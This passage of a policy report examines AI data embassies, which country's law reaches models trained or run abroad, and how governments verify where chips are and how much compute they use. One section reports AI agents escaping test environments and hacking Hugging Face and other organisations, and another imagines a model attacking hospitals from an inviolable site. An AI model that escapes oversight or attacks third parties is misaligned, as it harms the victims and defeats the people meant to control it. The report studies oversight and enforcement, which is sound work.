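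Other governments are interested in digital embassies. Malaysia's digital minister and a Swiss state secretary discussed them at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). The World Economic Forum has since published a non-binding framework for negotiating them. The Tony Blair Institute warns that nobody yet knows how many governments will want to put critical systems abroad.

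### What changes when the contents are an AI system

A backup is easy to host because it can stay encrypted. Estonia can encrypt a copy of its land registry at home, send it to Luxembourg and leave it there unread for years. An AI system, however, has to run in the host country, so its weights and its users' questions are normally held unencrypted in the chips' memory.

The Estonian treaty protects data that Estonia stores, and equipment that Estonia owns and uses for storage. It doesn't cover rented GPUs, and it may not cover a running model. Luxembourg's later treaty with the ICRC, in force since September 2023, would be a better template for an AI system. It covers data "stored and processed", as well as rented equipment and virtual machines, and bars Luxembourg from interfering "by cyber means". Raab-Gray and Marelli read this as a ban on remote surveillance and intrusion as well as physical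 entry.

AI would also cost much more to host. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks draws about 100 kilowatts, or 876,000 kilowatt-hours in a year of constant use. At an assumed €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about €131,000, roughly half of what Estonia paid for its whole site.

The host can't supply everything the system needs. Chips fail and need replacing, and their software needs updates from the vendor. Luxembourg can promise not to touch the servers, but it can't make Nvidia ship parts or the US government license them. The Tony Blair Institute gives embargoes and providers' own access as examples of risks that a host's guarantees may not cover. Attackers can also get in through updates, but a state that refuses updates leaves known security holes open.

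Who owns the model also affects how a data embassy can use it. A developer that keeps its weights secret could run the model on its own cloud and let the embassy send it questions, but the questions would then leave the protected site. It could instead put a copy of the weights in the embassy. Under wording like Estonia's, anything the state stores there becomes part of its archives, so the developer couldn't get a local court to seize the copy if the state broke the licence. A published open-weight model avoids both problems, but the state would have to maintain it, and the original developer might be unable to withdraw it if it turned out to be dangerous.

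An AI model's users might also live anywhere. Estonia's population registry mainly concerns people in Estonia, but a model running on the same servers could answer questions from Luxembourg or Brazil, or attack computers there. People in both countries would have an interest in what happened inside the site, but Brazil's government would have no rights under the treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg.

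### Who holds the keys

With customer-held keys, a state keeps the keys to its encrypted data in a tamper-resistant device that it controls, often at home. Servers abroad must request a key to read the data, and the state can refuse. This gives stronger protection than creating a key and giving it to the cloud company to store. The World Economic Forum's framework recommends that hosts allow end-to-end encryption in which no intermediary holds the keys.

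These keys protect stored data from thieves, the operator's staff and the host's police, but they don't protect data once the servers decrypt it for use. A state can withhold its keys to make the stored data useless to others, but this also stops its own system from working.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while the system is running. The processor sets aside an isolated part of the machine that the operator's administrators and other software can't read. Before sending any data, the customer requests proof of what is running there, and the chip returns a digital fingerprint of the software, signed with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the fingerprint matches the expected software, the customer's device releases the decryption key to the isolated area. Nvidia has supported this on its data centre GPUs since the H100.

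The same method could help with a secret model. The developer and the state could each check the software and release their keys only to the isolated area, so the state couldn't copy the weights and the developer couldn't read the questions. Both would have to trust the chip maker and understand the software well enough to know what it does.

| Threat | Do customer-held keys help? | Does confidential computing help? |
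|---|---|---|
| Someone seizes the disks | Yes, if the state hasn't released the keys | Not by itself |
| An administrator looks at the memory while the model is running | No | Yes, unless the chip or software has a flaw |
| Someone attaches a device to the server's memory | No | Only partly; researchers have broken some versions this way |
| The chip maker vouches for a false chip | No | No |
| The model reveals secrets in its answers | No | No |
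| The operator or host turns off the power | No | No |

Physical attacks matter more in a data embassy than in most data centres, because the host state controls the building around the protected room. The treaty makes the room inviolable, which forbids the host's officials to enter, and encryption limits what they can learn if they enter anyway.

The same protections make oversight harder, because an operator that can't look inside the isolated area can't tell if a customer starts using a model for cyberattacks. An inspector could also use the chip's signed fingerprint to verify which software was running, but only if the customer agreed to share it.

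### A harmful model behind a closed door

Suppose a small state rents a data hall abroad under a treaty copied from Estonia's and runs an open-weight model there on its own chips. The model starts breaking into hospital networks in the host state and neighbouring countries. The host's police trace the attacks to the hall but are not allowed to enter it.

If criminals have hijacked the model, the customer state can deal with it fairly easily by shutting the system down remotely, sending its own investigators or inviting the police in. It has every reason to act quickly, though it needs staff who can. But if one of its intelligence agencies is running the attacks, the police need permission from the government they are investigating.

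The host might claim that an attack on a hospital is an emergency. It could argue this under the wording of Estonia's treaty, since such an attack endangers safety and needs an immediate response. But the treaty gives fire as its example, and an arbitrator might decide that the wording covers only physical dangers at the site. Monaco's wording would not help the host, because nobody needs to enter to protect the hall itself.

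Disconnecting the hall from the internet would be faster, wouldn't require entry, and would stop most of the harm within minutes, but it would conflict with the promise not to restrict communications. The host might do it anyway and argue that the customer had already broken Article 7 by misusing the premises. A tribunal would decide later who was right. Ending the treaty would be too slow, because the hall would remain inviolable for another 24 months.

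The Luxembourg treaties give no immunity to individuals, so the police could still question or arrest technicians who worked on the system and lived in the host state. This might not reveal much if the customer state ran everything from home.

Neighbouring governments could block traffic from the hall and put pressure on both states. The chip maker could stop sending updates, but the model would continue to run. If a private company operated the hall, the company's home state might be able to order it to act, which raises the question of whose law applies to the companies involved.

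Saudi Arabia's draft would give the host more freedom, because officials could intervene to protect the kingdom's vital interests. It is less clear whether they could intervene if all the victims were in other countries.

Defenders of data embassies can answer that the host agreed to these terms and can negotiate better ones. Luxembourg changed its terms between the Estonian and Monegasque treaties, and a host that doesn't like the risk can refuse to host AI. The World Economic Forum's framework recommends a joint commission to review monitoring data and audit results, along with AI safety evaluations suited to the sensitivity of the work. Neither Luxembourg treaty requires these measures.

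Exceptions weaken the protection that customers are paying for, so a host that insists on inspections could lose business to one that doesn't. The host also has to know when to use an exception, and it may learn about a harmful model only after the attacks begin.

Customers might find a power to disconnect the easiest exception to accept. The treaty could let the host cut the hall's internet connection for a few days on specified evidence, without entering the hall or reading any data, while the customer state investigated. Estonia could tolerate that if the servers held only backups. A government running its hospitals or tax system from the hall would find it much harder to accept.

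## Whose law applies to an AI model trained or run in another country?

Several countries' laws usually apply at once, but each government can enforce only part of the authority it claims. Suppose an American developer trains a model in Abu Dhabi, in a data centre run by an American cloud company, and sells it to the French labour ministry. The ministry's staff use the model to draft letters and sort benefit claims, and their questions go to the same cloud company's servers near Paris. The UAE, the United States, France and the EU all have authority over some part of this arrangement, and the cloud company could receive conflicting orders.

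### Four grounds for claiming authority

The UAE has authority over the data centre in Abu Dhabi, and France over the servers near Paris, because each is on that country's territory. The United States has authority over the developer and the cloud company because both are American.

A state can also claim authority over conduct abroad that affects its own market. In 1945, an American appeals court applied US competition law to an agreement among foreign aluminium producers that was meant to limit imports into the United States. A state has an easier case when the foreign company sells directly to its residents, because it can make following its rules a condition of selling.

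The last ground for applying a country's law abroad is control of an exported good, such as the American chips in Abu Dhabi. Few other countries make goods that give them this kind of control.

Extraterritoriality means a state's powers governing legal relationships outside its territory, according to a dictionary of international law cited by the French senator Richard (2025) in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*. A state can pass a law that applies abroad more easily than it can enforce one. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states fairly free to make laws about events abroad, but held that a state can't exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A French inspector therefore can't enter the hall in Abu Dhabi without the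 United Arab Emirates' permission, whatever French law requires of the developer. France has to enforce its law through what it can reach, such as the company's French office, bank accounts and customers.

In the example, the division looks roughly like this:

| Authority | Ground | Whom it can press | What it may demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Territory | Cloud company, owner of the building, staff in Abu Dhabi | Permits, records, entry to the site, a shutdown |
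| United States | Nationality | Developer and cloud company | The ministry's data, the developer's own records |
| United States | Exported chips | Chip supplier, whoever holds the chips | Licences, with conditions on who uses the chips |
| European Commission | Sales in the EU | Developer | Documents, access to the model, safety measures, withdrawal from sale, fines |
| France | Territory, and its role as buyer | Cloud company's site near Paris, the developer as seller | Entry to the French site, data under French law, contract terms |

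### American access to the ministry's data

The CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American prosecutors had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that US warrants did not apply to data stored abroad, and an appeals court agreed. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court ruled. A provider of communications or remote computing services must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored inside or outside the United States.

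To get the content of messages, investigators need a search warrant from an American judge. Richard explains that the judge must find reasonable grounds to think the data contains evidence of a crime within US jurisdiction. She reads the law as covering foreign subsidiaries of American companies and even non-American companies with American customers.

Suppose the FBI is investigating a fraud in which someone corresponded with the French labour ministry. It could serve a warrant on the cloud company in the United States for the ministry's stored questions and the model's answers. The company could not refuse on the ground that the servers are near Paris, because the test is whether it can retrieve the data.

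Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data has no force in the EU unless it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. So the cloud company might have to break either American or European law. It could ask the American judge to weigh France's interests under the doctrine of comity, the respect that courts give to other countries' laws, but the judge could still order disclosure.

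The CLOUD Act also lets the US government make agreements that remove this conflict. The US agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. Each lets police in one country send an order for data about serious crime to a provider in the other without going through the other government, but French prosecutors can't use either agreement. Under the British agreement, British orders can't target Americans and American orders can't target people in Britain. British police gain more than the FBI does, because most of the big providers are American.

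The EU has adopted a similar power. Its 2023 e-evidence regulation lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence wherever the data is, as Microsoft's representative pointed out to French MPs. A French prosecutor could use it to demand data that a provider serving Europe had stored in Abu Dhabi. Richard also lists Chinese and Indian laws that let those governments demand data held abroad.

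### Surveillance under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of non-Americans they reasonably believe to be outside the United States, without a warrant for each target. A special court approves the programme's categories and procedures for up to a year at a time. The categories are counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). The French labour ministry is part of a foreign government, so its officials could be lawful targets even if nobody suspected them of a crime.

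A provider that receives a directive must help, and usually has to keep the directive secret. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it widened the definition of a provider to include many companies with access to the equipment that carries or stores communications. The new definition probably covers many data centre operators as well as the cloud companies.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because in March the court approved it until 17 March 2027. Providers still have to comply and risk fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). The House passed a renewal in April, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. In late November, Senator Mark Warner said the only way to renew the law in 2026 was to attach it to a larger bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill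 the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

The fight in Congress is mostly about Americans whose messages the agencies collect incidentally. The court's March ruling is still secret, but it reportedly objected to how analysts searched for Americans' messages (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*). The proposed reforms mainly concern searches of Americans' data, so they would do little for a French official. Even if section 702 ended, Executive Order 12333 would still authorise American agencies to gather intelligence abroad by their own technical means.

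In 2015 and again in 2020, EU judges struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States because of laws like these. A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, now lets certified companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, receive the data. In September 2025, an EU court rejected a challenge to it by Philippe Latombe, a French MP who later questioned all three companies under oath.

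### Microsoft's testimony and the "sovereign" clouds

Microsoft made its June 2025 admission to the French Senate in response to questions about data from UGAP, the central purchasing body that schools and town halls use. Microsoft examines each American request and resists those it thinks unfounded, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. But ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company as saying, "if we are compelled, we provide the data". Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, added that this had never happened.

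In May 2026, Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur of Latombe's committee in the National Assembly, put a similar question to Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She asked whether they would have to hand over French data once an American judge had confirmed an order for it and they had no appeals left. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, answered that the company challenges every request, has never disclosed data from a European public administration, and had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. AWS replied that the question had never arisen, because it had given the US government no data from customers outside the United States. Only Google's representative answered directly, saying that his company does what judges tell it to do, whether they are French, German or American.

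Latombe doubted the numbers, since a company can't publish a precise count of secret orders. Google reports its orders under the surveillance act only in bands, such as 0 to 500, and its French staff don't know more than that. The records are reassuring about the past, but they don't change the companies' legal duty. Chatelain interpreted the refusals to answer yes or no as a yes.

All three companies also pointed to "sovereign" versions of their clouds, which cut the link with the American parent to different degrees.

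| Service | Who runs it | American company's role |
|---|---|---|
| Bleu | A French company that Orange and Capgemini created | Microsoft supplies the technology but has no shares and no operational control |
| S3NS | Thales, the French defence company | Google supplies the technology and has an observer's seat without a vote or a veto |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS, with staff in the EU | Amazon's own service, on separate infrastructure |

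Bleu and S3NS address the nationality problem by changing who holds the data. If the labour ministry ran a copy of the model on S3NS, the American developer and Google would have none of the ministry's questions or the model's answers to hand over. AWS changes the staff, the location and the network, but Amazon would still have to answer to an American court, so AWS's protection depends mainly on its claim that its operators can't access customers' data.

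The French state requires SecNumCloud certification for its most sensitive cloud data, and whether a provider can qualify depends on who owns it. According to Richard, the provider must have its head office in the EU, and non-European shareholders may hold no more than 24% individually or 39% together. S3NS has the certificate, and Google accepts that it could never get one itself. Even a certified provider may not be entirely beyond the reach of US courts, since Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do business in the United States. But a US judge would find it much harder to compel a French operator that controls its own servers than an American one.

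The labour ministry would need a service like this if its claims files counted as particularly sensitive under a French law of 2024. That law protects legally secret data, and data essential to the state's work, where a leak could harm public order, safety, health or intellectual property. Compliance has been patchy. The health ministry has kept its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud since 2019. The Senate inquiry's report, *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, identified a French alternative that seemed to meet the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Certified services still cost 25 to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones.

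### EU rules for models trained elsewhere

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are and wherever they trained it. The developer's sale to the French ministry is enough. Moving the training run from Texas to Abu Dhabi, or from Abu Dhabi to Paris, would change nothing in the developer's duties under the Act. (If the buyer were the defence ministry and it used the system only for military purposes, the system would fall outside the Act.)

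The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. If the run in Abu Dhabi took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of what Grok 4 needed, the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It could argue that the model isn't dangerous despite its size. Unless that argument succeeded, it would have to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it found, and report serious incidents. It would also have to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission could therefore ask about the security of the data centre in Abu Dhabi, though EU officials have no right to enter it.

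The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its officials may request technical records, examine how models work, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The Act lets them evaluate a model themselves or appoint independent experts, with access through the developer's interface or the source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

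Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that ignores the request can face a fine. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the Commission can't remove a model and that fines are the most it can impose. He is right that the company has to do the withdrawing, but for a developer that serves its model from its own machines, a request backed by a possible fine is close to a ban. The request has much less effect on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

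### Research, internal use and evidence abroad

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. So while the model was still in development in Abu Dhabi, the developer could have run dangerous experiments on it, and the Act would not have covered the experiments themselves.

Internal use is harder to classify. A developer might never sell its strongest model, and instead have its own engineers use it to write code and design the next one. According to MLex, the Commission thinks internal use "might" count as placing a model on the market, and plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this isn't enough for legal certainty. He argues that the danger begins when the technology exists, which can be long before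 launch.

Collecting evidence is difficult even when the law clearly applies. The Act's articles on general-purpose models don't let officials search a developer's offices or data centres, in Europe or elsewhere. The Commission has to ask the company for information, and can punish it for refusing or giving false answers. It has had these powers only since August 2026. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* commented that EU regulators depended on companies volunteering.

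The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic took longer to provide its Mythos model. It agreed in principle in June, but ENISA got access more than three months later, about five months after Anthropic first announced the model. The Commission's new powers may have helped ENISA get access, but the Commission hasn't said so.

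### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the European Commission before going public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Around the end of August another incident involving OpenAI's models and a German website came to light.

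The incidents test the Act's reach because the Act usually applies once a model is sold, and these models were still in testing. In October, a Commission official said the EU's position is that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes him, predicts that the companies will contest such a broad reading in court.

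Both sides have decent arguments. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission can argue that a model that attacks a real company has plainly reached the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. The companies could answer that they never offered these models to anyone in Europe, and that an accident doesn't count as placing a product on the market. The Commission is in effect applying the Act on the basis of harm rather than sales, which the text supports less clearly.

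In October the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month, though it might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that officials could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would avoid part of the argument about sales, because the fault would lie in how the companies assessed risk beforehand.

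The published accounts of these requests don't give the location of the test machines. If the tests had taken place in Abu Dhabi, the Commission would have the same claim and the same difficulties, but it would also have little hope of examining the machines unless the developer or the UAE chose to help.

### What only the host state can do

Because the host state controls planning permission, power and water, it can attach conditions before construction starts, when the company most needs its approval. The UAE could refuse power to a new data hall unless the operator agreed to notify it of every training run above a certain size. France could do the same at home but couldn't impose the condition in Abu Dhabi. The EU can require notice only from developers that want to sell in Europe.

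Once the site is running, the host country's police can question the technicians and, unless the site is inviolable, seize servers. Foreign investigators who want a server in Abu Dhabi have to ask the UAE for it, and the UAE may refuse.

Governments have made little use of this advantage to regulate AI training. None appears to require a developer to get a licence or pass a safety test simply because it trains a large model on that country's soil. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply to a company that trained a model in France and offered it only outside the EU. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China and exclude development work that doesn't reach that public. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 came closer to regulating training by location, since it covered frontier models developed in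 the state as well as those deployed there. Host governments have a reason to hold back, because a developer that dislikes the rules can train somewhere else.

Older laws, most clearly copyright law, do depend on where training happens. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided in November 2025, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A developer can therefore train in a country whose copyright law suits it. The EU has tried to limit this advantage by requiring everyone who sells a general-purpose model there to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, wherever the training took place.

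Location matters most in an emergency. If the model in Abu Dhabi started attacking hospitals, the UAE could cut the power within the hour. The United States could press the developer and the cloud company to shut the model down remotely, and would probably succeed if the companies still had control. France could protect its own networks and stop its ministry from using the model. The Commission could demand measures and threaten a fine, but it was still assessing OpenAI's written answers more than four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

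Cutting the power in Abu Dhabi wouldn't stop the copy near Paris that answers the ministry's questions. Only France could shut that copy down by force. If the developer also had copies in Texas and Malaysia, each host country could stop the copy on its own territory, but only the developer could stop them all.

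## Who can see what is trained or run in a data centre abroad?

The developer and the operator can see most of what happens in a foreign data centre, and governments see little unless one of those companies tells them. A government needs to know that a model exists and where it runs before it can use its legal powers over the site or the company. Parties in different countries each hold some of that information, and they rarely have to combine it.

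| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its own sales; the location and use of chips whose operators run its monitoring software | Buyers further down a chain of resellers; what the chips compute |
| Operator | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, power draw, the amount of network traffic | The model, the data and users' questions, if the customer protects them well |
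| Developer | Code, training data, total compute, test results, and users' questions if it runs the model itself | What other people do with copies of its weights |
| Host state | Building and grid applications, electricity use, chip imports | The operator's customers, unless its law makes the operator name them |
| Home state of the chip maker (the United States) | Export filings, licence records, monthly reports on some shipments | Most customers of foreign operators; what the chips compute |
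| Safety institutes | The models and test results that developers show them | Models that developers keep to themselves; the training site |

In the invented example of a Singaporean developer renting 50,000 H100s in Malaysia, the chips would draw about 70 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. The electricity company would be sure to notice that much demand, and might even guess whether the chips were training a model or running one. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a 2026 review, describes training as a steady load that keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while inference rises and falls with demand. But a popular chatbot with users in many time zones could also draw fairly steady power, and hourly meter readings wouldn't show what a model could do, whether it was being trained or used.

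The quality of import records depends on the host state's customs law. Singapore and Malaysia have laws on trade in sensitive goods, Thailand hasn't fully implemented its own, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade rules, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. Private equity firms, pension funds and cloud companies may all own part of a data centre, so officials can also struggle to tell who controls it.

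Safety institutes know the most about what models can do, but they depend on developers for access. That access can take months even after a developer agrees to give it, as the EU's cybersecurity agency found with Anthropic's Mythos.

### Reports and records that governments already get

Several laws now produce information about foreign data centres or the models trained in them, but each law sends it to a different office.

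| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it | Do other governments get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of a foreign data centre's customer checks | The data centre | Its chip supplier, and BIS if it asks | Not routinely |
| Monthly reports on chips for American companies in five countries | The supplier | BIS | Not routinely |
| US export filings | The exporter | BIS, the US Census Bureau and US customs | Not routinely |
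| Chip imports and electricity use in Malaysia (announced in November 2026) | The data centre | The Malaysian government | Unclear |
| Training compute, training time and energy use of models sold in the EU | The developer | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Possibly, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Energy use of EU data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | The operator | National authorities and an EU database | EU members contribute to the database; the public sees only totals |

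The American monthly reports are due on the first business day of the following month. Under the same November rule, a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the buyer that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission, according to National Law Review. The warning matters because BIS otherwise knows little about what happens after delivery. Its export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many are on site today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

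Malaysia's disclosure could fill part of that gap. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). If Malaysia shared its import figures with the US, BIS could compare them with its own export filings, and a large mismatch would suggest that someone had diverted chips on the way. Electricity figures would also help, because an operator that claims to run 50,000 chips on 10 megawatts probably doesn't have that many.

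The EU keeps records on AI models and on data centres' energy use, but the two sets aren't linked. A developer that sells a model in Europe has to document the training compute, but the AI Act's list of required information doesn't include where the training took place. The energy reports give a data centre's location but not the models trained there, and they cover only data centres inside the EU. A European official could therefore know that a model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train without knowing that it was trained in Abu Dhabi.

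### What customer checks can catch

Governments learn who is using a foreign data centre mainly through customer checks, because the operator has to ask who the customer is before accepting payment. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters collect high-risk buyers' registration numbers, ownership structures, directors, intended uses and data centre addresses, and screen the names against US sanctions and export lists. Commercial software can search company filings for hidden links to a restricted firm, but it will miss any link that isn't in its database.

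The checks are much better at establishing who a customer is than what it will do with the compute. An operator can compare the customer's line of business with its declared use, and should question, for example, a small biology laboratory that wants thousands of chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this comparison as low, because a sophisticated buyer can set up a company with a plausible reason to need the compute.

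A customer can also spread its work across several operators so that none of them sees the total. Banks face the same problem with fraud, and American law lets them share warning signs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar system for cloud companies. They also want BIS to accredit private auditors to review the checks, partly because BIS is short of money and staff. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, which they think would still not be enough.

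For AI safety, the most useful addition to customer checks would be a question about the size of the planned training run. An operator that already has to ask who owns a customer could also ask this, and report large runs to the host government.

### Timing a chip's reply

Governments can check where a chip is by measuring how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its built-in secret key and sends back. Another chip can't give the right answer because it has a different key.

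Nothing travels faster than light, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of reply time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore contacts a chip that is supposed to be just across the border in Johor. If the reply arrives in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres and can't be in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

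A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested connection. An operator can always add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so the check works best with a landmark server near each approved site. With several servers, an inspector can narrow down the position by finding where the circles around them overlap, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

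The method has worked on real rented machines. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used public internet probes to time replies from a server with Nvidia B200 chips. The nearest probe got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the server within 79 kilometres of that probe. Combining 168 probes put it within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider named. An older V100 chip had fewer probes nearby, and the result was only accurate to within 270 kilometres. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but these providers weren't trying to cheat.

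A cheating operator could move a chip to a forbidden country and relay its messages through an approved site. The relay adds delay, so an inspector can catch it by setting a strict deadline for replies. But reply times also vary for chips that are where they should be, so the inspector has to allow some slack to avoid rejecting them. Each extra millisecond lets the operator hide the chip about 100 kilometres farther away.

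Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) propose in *5G CATS* to reduce this slack by building a 5G radio into the chip's package, so that its replies bypass the operator's computers. In their simulations, honest replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, and the inspector rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away. On ordinary 5G, it rejected every relayed reply only when the relay was 2,000 kilometres away. To keep working, the chip would need a short-lived electronic permit, issued each time it passed the test. The scheme would require new hardware, and the simulations had only one chip per 5G cell, while a real site might have thousands.

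Timing a chip's replies over an ordinary internet connection would be much cheaper to introduce. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. But a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't reply, so inspectors would still lose track of it between the factory and the data centre. Someone who took over a landmark server could also falsify the measurements.

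### Nvidia's location software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, which became generally available in May 2026, uses a program that the operator installs on its own servers. NVIDIA (2026) says the program sends the company's cloud service an inventory of the chips, along with their power use, temperature, workload levels and proof that nobody has altered their built-in software. Nvidia estimates the chips' location from communication delays with its own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

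The software was voluntary at first, so a smuggler could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. More than 100,000 GPUs now run it, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is a small share of the chips in use, since Colossus 2 alone holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

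Nvidia hasn't said how it will enforce the requirement or punish companies that refuse (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*), though it could presumably stop supplying them. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it doesn't cover governments that run their own data centres or the big American cloud companies that will probably run much of the capacity in South-East Asia and the Gulf. The operator also still controls the computers that run the software, so it could interfere with the software.

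Congress may soon make some kind of check compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which is not yet law. The bill was introduced in May 2025 and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

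The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and lets the department choose which kind. It could choose timed location signals, but periodic inspections or statements from companies could also be enough. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by someone who admits to having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced, so operators could prepare for them. The objection is sound. In a 2026 American criminal case, prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors replica servers with fake labels after sending the real ones to China.

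The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia now requires some customers to use its location software, so the basic idea is very likely feasible, though making the tracking difficult to cheat may be harder.

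### Measuring how much compute a customer uses

Location checks don't reveal how much work a chip is doing. An operator can work that out from its billing records and usage logs:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × average share of peak × seconds

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. If the Singaporean developer's 50,000 chips average 40% of that rate, they perform a total of about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in just under six days.

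Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies report each large customer's total compute use to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. This would suit a limit on how much compute a restricted customer may use. Reports this infrequent would be too slow for safety, because a dangerous model could have been on sale for months by the time anyone read the report. A government that wanted to test such a model before release would need notice before the training run began, and could then use the logs to check the developer's claims.

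Usage totals also don't distinguish one big training run from a million chatbot conversations. To tell them apart, an inspector has to look at how the chips behave.

### Telling training from inference

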